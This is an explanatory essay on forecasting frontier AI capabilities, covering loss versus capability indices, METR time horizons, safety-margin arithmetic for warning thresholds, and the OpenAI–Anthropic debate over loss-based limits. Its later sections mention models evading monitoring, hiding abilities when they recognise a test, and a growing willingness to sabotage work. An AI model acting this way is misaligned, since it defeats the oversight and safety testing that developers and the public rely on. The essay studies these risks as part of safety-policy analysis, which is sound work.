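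OpenAI's o1 and o3 were its first *reasoning models*, trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. o1 scores 15.5 points above GPT-4o at the same loss. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain about 16.6 points a year on its own index, so the difference equals nearly a year of progress at that rate. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, highlights GPT-4.5, which scores 12 points below o3 despite a clearly lower loss, so ranking the two by loss would put the weaker model first.

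Reinforcement learning does not change this number because OpenAI measures it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki also says that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. Kaplan's figures show how large a gain the measurement leaves out.

Loss still matters, since GPT-4.5 did not have o1's kind of training but scores 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. If every further fall of 0.028 were worth 10 points, lowering the loss from 0.904 to 0.76 would add about 51 points, or three years of progress at Epoch's rate. The indices show no gain close to that size for 2026. One pair of models can't establish a rule, but the comparison suggests that the link function from loss to capability is far from linear or changes over time.

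Ivanov measured that change in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its loss after pretraining. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points per year of release date (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so the rise at constant loss was 52% of that rate (interval 35% to 75%).

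For a forecaster, this means that the loss at which an ability appears changes over time. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, but they trained all their models on the same data and did not vary post-training. In Ivanov's data, a model released a year later reaches a given score with a higher loss. If a dangerous ability first appeared at a loss of 0.70, later models might have it at 0.72 or 0.75. Ivanov doubts whether the exact figure applies to the leading closed models. His formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but he fitted it to existing models and has not yet used it to predict new ones.

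Lower loss sometimes comes with greater capability. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased internal model of November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

### Jumps that come from elicitation

*Elicitation* means bringing out what a model can already do, with better prompts, tools or further training. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply it. If this is right, a model's loss indicates something like its potential, and its actual performance can jump when developers find a better way to use that potential.

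Such a leap can be especially large on long tasks. Suppose a model is 95% reliable per step, and developers let it run its own code, which enables it to find and fix four out of five mistakes. Its effective reliability per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 37%. The underlying network may be the same, so nobody could have predicted the gain from its loss curve.

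It is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has or also creates new ones. Either way, the pretraining loss does not reflect the gain. The date of the jump depends on when researchers discover a technique and decide to use it on a large scale. Developers can also apply the technique to a model they trained months earlier, so the ability may appear without any new pretraining.

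The arrival of reasoning models clearly changed the trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability since 2023: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions of the next six months' results, then added a data point and repeated the process.

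On three of the four measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher, reflecting a one-off jump, and rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on any single measure, so Epoch could not say exactly how fast progress had become.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not targeted such conditions with reinforcement learning. This result would be expected if the jump came from better elicitation, which helps less on tests that restrict it. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might have gone undetected. Epoch also warns that the three measures that did accelerate mostly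 cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

Epoch's method imitates forecasting, but forecasters at the time could not have drawn its best curve, because its two lines depend on knowing that reasoning models exist. In the first half of 2024, before these models came out, a forecaster with the same data could have fitted only a single trend, which would have missed both the jump and the steeper slope.

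In a recent comment in the 2024 LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that the ECI scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Many people attribute the later speed-up to AI agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist suggests instead that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speed-ups and reached Anthropic later. Anthropic's data are sparse and noisy, so both explanations remain open. If nostalgebraist is right, the second speed-up was much easier to foresee than the first, because anyone who had seen OpenAI's could have expected one at Anthropic once it adopted similar training. The date would still have depended on Anthropic.

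### Scoring a time-horizon forecast

Time horizons offer the clearest test of forecasts for frontier models, because METR publishes them regularly and people have recorded predictions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March she thought this was too cautious and raised it, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Extending the trend from there to the end of December gives 59 hours if horizons double every 131 days, and 80 hours if they double every 110.

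In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. At first glance, Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours looks excellent and her revision looks like a mistake. The January forecast was off by only a sixth of a doubling, or about 19 days of progress at the latest rate.

But the November figure comes from a different set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. The new tasks are harder, so the same models might have had much longer horizons on the old ones. METR's original chart ended in May 2026, and no year-end figure exists for the tasks Cotra had in mind when she made her forecast.

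The estimates are also too uncertain to show which of the two predictions was more accurate. The 95% interval around the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes 24, 27 and 59. January's forecast was probably about the right size, but it is unclear whether the revision improved it.

A trend forecast can also be roughly right partly by luck. The best time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. METR has published doubling times of 196, 131 and 110 days for different periods. Over the next twenty months, these would have raised the time horizon to about 9, 25 and 47 hours respectively. The 131-day doubling time gives a result very close to the November figure, but a forecaster in March 2025 could not have been sure that it was the one to use.

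### Equal multiples are not equal steps

A chart of time horizons uses a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked whether the two really are equal steps for an AI model. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's original 228 software tasks with a formula for the odds of success:

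ln(chance of success / chance of failure) = α − β × *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, α is the model's ability, β is a constant and *f* converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR assumes that every doubling of the time adds the same amount of difficulty, which makes *f* a straight line on a logarithmic time axis. Nguyen and Fithian let *f* bend and found that it is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take a few minutes.

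A model's 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the two terms on the right cancel out, so where *f* is flat, a small gain in ability moves the horizon a long way. As a hypothetical example, suppose difficulty rises by 0.2 units between 3 and 30 minutes and by 1 unit between 30 minutes and 5 hours. If models gain 0.1 units of ability a month, their horizon takes two months to grow tenfold, from 3 to 30 minutes, and then ten months to grow tenfold again. The chart would show a jump followed by a slowdown, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

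Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all twelve of their scoring measures. Most of the advantage came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They were surprised to find that their estimates of the models' abilities, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's original horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

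Extrapolating beyond the data is a bigger problem for forecasts. The original tasks take people 30 hours at most, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the straight line. The horizon could rise tenfold without any unusual progress in AI if *f* is flat between 30 and 300 hours, or seem to stall if *f* is steep there. A forecast of when models will reach 100 hours therefore depends partly on tasks that METR has yet to build.

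### Forecasting an average and naming an ability

In 2026, extrapolating a capability index would have given better forecasts than extrapolating the loss. The loss changed pace sharply in February, although it is supposedly the smoother and more fundamental quantity. The indices stayed on trend, so extending their 2025 trend lines would have been about right. An index combines many benchmarks, so a disappointing result on one can offset a surprise on another.

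The same forecast would not have helped much in predicting what the models would be able to do. An extra 16 points on the index could come from mathematics, programming or general knowledge, so no one could have inferred from the number that models would start to settle famous mathematical problems during the year.

The link between an index and a particular ability is clearest in the statistical model behind Epoch's mathematics index. It gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

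1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's score, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* says how sharply success depends on the gap between them. For a benchmark that some models have already partly solved, the results reveal *a* and *b*. A forecaster who can predict θ can then work out roughly when models will pass. For something that no model has done, *b* is unknown. If the forecaster's guess at *b* is off by 10 points, and the best models gain 16.6 points a year, the predicted date will be off by about seven months, even if the forecast of the index itself is perfect.

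Time horizons also average over differences between tasks. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours tends to be reliable at some four-hour tasks and hopeless at others, rather than having an even chance on each. When a model attempted the same task several times in METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, whereas the kind of formula METR uses implies about 60%. The horizon therefore gives a fair idea of how many tasks of that length a model will solve, but not which ones.

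The gap is widest for work that a computer can't check. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports these results alongside continued exponential gains on tasks with checkable answers. Someone who had correctly predicted a time horizon of about a day, and assumed it applied to research work in general, would have expected models to succeed at both designing evaluations and scoring arguments.

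## Warning thresholds and safety margins

Safety rules for frontier models mostly rely on warning thresholds rather than on predicting when a dangerous ability will appear. A developer decides what level of an ability would be dangerous, sets a warning threshold below it, and tests its models at intervals. While results stay below the threshold, the developer continues its work, assuming that no model can go from there to the dangerous level before the next test.

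According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' safety frameworks identify dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. The frameworks also link test results to decisions about building or releasing a model. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

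### How large the margin has to be

Suppose a progress measure is rising towards a dangerous level τ, and the developer sets the alarm lower by a margin *m*. The worst case is a test that finds the measure just below the alarm. Nobody acts, and the measure keeps rising until the next test, a time Δ later. If it can rise by at most *M* per unit of time, it will still be below τ at that test as long as

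*m* > *M* × Δ

The developer also needs some time *R* to respond once the alarm goes off, and the test may read too low by an amount *e*. The full condition is then

*m* > *M* × (Δ + *R*) + *e*

Here *M* is the fastest plausible rate of progress, which past data can't establish. If the developer uses the average rate instead, the margin will be too small when progress speeds up, which is when it matters most.

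In OpenAI's loss record, for example, loss falls as models improve, so an alarm would be set above the dangerous value. Suppose a developer considers a log-perplexity of 0.70 dangerous and sets the alarm at 0.72, a margin of 0.02. At 0.022 a year, the rate that Cotra and Denain found before February 2026, the margin lasts about 11 months, so testing every six months would trigger the alarm before a model reached the dangerous level. At the later rate of 0.156 a year, the margin lasts 47 days, so a model that narrowly missed the alarm at one test could reach the dangerous level more than four months before the next.

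| Time between tests | Margin needed at 0.022 a year | Margin needed at 0.156 a year | The same, with two months to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| 3 months | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| 6 months | 0.011 | 0.078 | 0.104 |
| 12 months | 0.022 | 0.156 | 0.182 |

A developer could choose the margin of 0.104 and keep testing twice a year. But if progress then returned to the slower rate, the alarm would go off almost five years before the danger arrived, and people might well have stopped taking the alarm seriously by then.

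### Counting compute instead of months

A developer doesn't have to guess the speed of progress if it measures both the interval between tests and the safety margin in *effective compute*, because it decides how much compute to use before the next test. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having twice the compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with the warning threshold set sixfold below the dangerous level. A model just below the threshold at one test would still be a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous level at the next. The policy also required tests every three months, because finetuning and better tools can improve a model without new pretraining.

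It is hard to know whether a model with a given test score is still a sixfold increase in compute away from danger, because that requires forecasting how the ability grows with compute. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

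Smooth progress is a weak reason for confidence, since a smooth curve can have any steepness. Anthropic's observations of earlier models were better evidence, but only while later models improved at a similar rate.

The same update lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic had finished one round three days late and found that the extra time produced better elicitation. In the margin condition, a longer interval raises *M* × Δ and better elicitation lowers *e*, so the change makes the alarm safer only if *e* falls by more than the three extra months add to *M* × Δ.

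Anthropic's current policy illustrates ordinary progress with a ninefold increase in effective compute over a year, and doubled progress with an 81-fold increase. Over six months, the increases would be threefold and ninefold. A sixfold buffer would therefore be enough for twice-yearly tests at the ordinary rate but too small at the doubled rate.

### What the frameworks require

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. In it, Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. The policy describes the thresholds in words and recommends that any developer whose models reach one make a strong argument that the models are safe. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which it planned to issue every three to six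 months. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. However, outsiders now have fewer numbers to check.

One of the new thresholds concerns the speed of progress. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities in general start to improve twice as fast. It measures this speed-up against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the speed-up.

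A doubling in the rate of progress is useful to monitor because it halves the time that every other margin lasts. But a change in the rate takes time to show up in data, and margins chosen for the old rate may run out first. The policy partly deals with this by counting a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, but that again requires a forecast. The choice of measure also matters. Capability indices showed no break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, so a rule based on general capabilities could have missed the change.

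Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to stating the margin condition in words. The first version, from May 2024, set a goal of testing models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of finetuning progress. The February 2025 version replaced these figures with regular testing and an *alert threshold*, a score that indicates a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If progress becomes too fast for the buffer to remain adequate, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. This is the right adjustment if someone notices the acceleration in time.

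Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also commit to making forecasts. They define tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not reached, and estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They also commit to running lighter tests at trigger points during development, which they can define by time or training compute, and to setting a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements made after a test and for tests that fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, but developers choose its size. The estimates could become valuable in a few years, when people can compare them with what happened.

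### OpenAI's proposal for limits on loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that developers should compare their models by loss and use loss in shared safety standards. They would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Loss has advantages as a warning signal. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it gives an earlier warning than tests of the finished model. It also remains informative, whereas many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Mowshowitz quotes a comment that loss is a better basis for limits than compute, because much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on loss also doesn't require a list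 of dangerous abilities. If lower loss makes models more capable in general, the limit offers some protection against abilities nobody has named.

But the same generality makes it hard to say where the limit should be. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says Pachocki acknowledges this. It lists four problems from his post: loss is hard to compare between companies, has no direct link to tests that people could act on, misses progress outside pretraining, and has an unknown floor.

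Kaplan welcomes the proposal and wants to collaborate on shared measures, but has three objections to using loss as a limit. 凤凰网 summarises them.

A limit on loss ignores gains from reinforcement learning, so it would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if his results for open-weight models carry over to leading closed ones. Suppose an ability became dangerous at a capability score 10 points above that of today's best open-weight model. At the rates Ivanov measured, models would reach that score in about nine months without a cap and about 17 months with loss held constant.

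The second objection is that developers could easily evade a limit by training in a way that worsens the loss without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, because it gives the right token a probability of zero. An auditor would spot that immediately, but would find it much harder to judge a company that had changed its tokenizer or training objective for reasons that might be legitimate. This problem is specific to limits, because a developer using loss privately to forecast its own models gains nothing by distorting it.

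Kaplan's third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. The concern is reasonable, but companies already have strong reasons to expand reinforcement learning, and nobody has measured how much further a limit would push them.

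Larsen and colleagues also warn that a limit could itself cause a sudden capability gain. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped them from using those methods in a frontier model. Suppose the unused methods would lower loss by 0.156 a year and the limit lasts six months. Published losses would stay flat during that time, and the first large model trained afterwards could have a loss 0.078 lower than the last one, nearly four times the margin of 0.02 in the earlier example.

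Even so, they conclude that the proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party enforced it. They think it would buy time, expect people to notice the worst evasions, and see its incompleteness as a reason to add other limits. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer than loss to the dangers that worry people, and the first would have shown the jump from GPT-4o to o1. But the first two require a finished model, so they give less warning than loss does. A model that recognises a test may also hide its ability to evade monitoring, and a company could lower its model's capability score by putting less effort into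 elicitation.

Kaplan suggests combining these measures with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After training a new model, a company would wait for a period before developing stronger AI with internal models that could advance the frontier. This would lower *M*, the speed of progress in the margin condition, rather than widen the margin.

The two companies disagree less than the argument suggests, because Pachocki's limits would include measurements other than loss, and Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures. They differ more on who would do the checking. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), a news article, notes that Kaplan's post discusses independent testers and evaluators placed inside companies, while OpenAI's essays include no outside checks. Each company currently measures loss on its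 own code, so their numbers aren't comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily solve this with a shared test set.

### Warnings that come without a date

A car's fuel light is useful because the remaining fuel will nearly always get the car to a filling station, even though the light doesn't show when the engine will stop, which depends on the speed and the road. An alarm for AI can work the same way, but it has to come early enough for people to respond and be right often enough that they do respond.

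Setting a warning threshold is easier than forecasting when a gain will happen. In Howe's copying experiments, halving the learning rate made the predicted date wrong, but the precursor still appeared before the gain, so it would have worked as a warning.

In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. Google thought a later version might reach that level within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards without needing a more exact date.

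Developers can't always tell whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

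Acting early makes sense when an unnecessary response would do little harm. If a missed danger would do a thousand times as much harm as an unnecessary response, and the response would prevent it, responding is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 1,000. For a serious risk, writing a report easily meets that standard. Stopping a large training run costs far more, so a developer will want an alarm that is rarely wrong.

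### Dangers with and without an alarm

Warning thresholds work best for abilities that people have already identified and can measure by degree. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum describes an experiment in which novices simulate the main steps, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in success rates between the two groups can vary in size, so a developer can set the warning threshold well below the level it fears.

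The ability to develop new kinds of biological weapon is much harder to grade. Anthropic sets that threshold at a model that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists on a well-funded team. It has a lower threshold for weapons that already exist, and already applies safeguards meant for that level. But nobody knows how much progress lies between the two thresholds, so crossing the lower one is little evidence of how close a model is to the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, but doubted that tests for it would give advance warning of a step change. That doubt is justified unless the tests include intermediate tasks that models begin to pass well before they become dangerous.

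A developer can argue that a model is safe if it fails at something easier than the dangerous task, but even a good test stops supporting this argument once models pass it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, warns that companies justify releasing models partly by such upper bounds on risk. It suggests testing models on unsolved problems. These won't run out soon, but a model either solves one or doesn't, so they may give little warning before the first success.

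Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* identifies two further weaknesses in its assessment of the danger from models with harmful goals. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could make the results misleadingly reassuring. Their abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly with scale. A tendency, such as a willingness to sabotage work, can grow without a matching increase in any ability, so a safety margin based on capability scores doesn't protect against it.

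Developers cannot set a specific warning threshold for an ability that nobody has thought to test, however often they run their other tests. A limit on loss or general capability might still delay the ability, but nobody would know whether the limit was strict enough.
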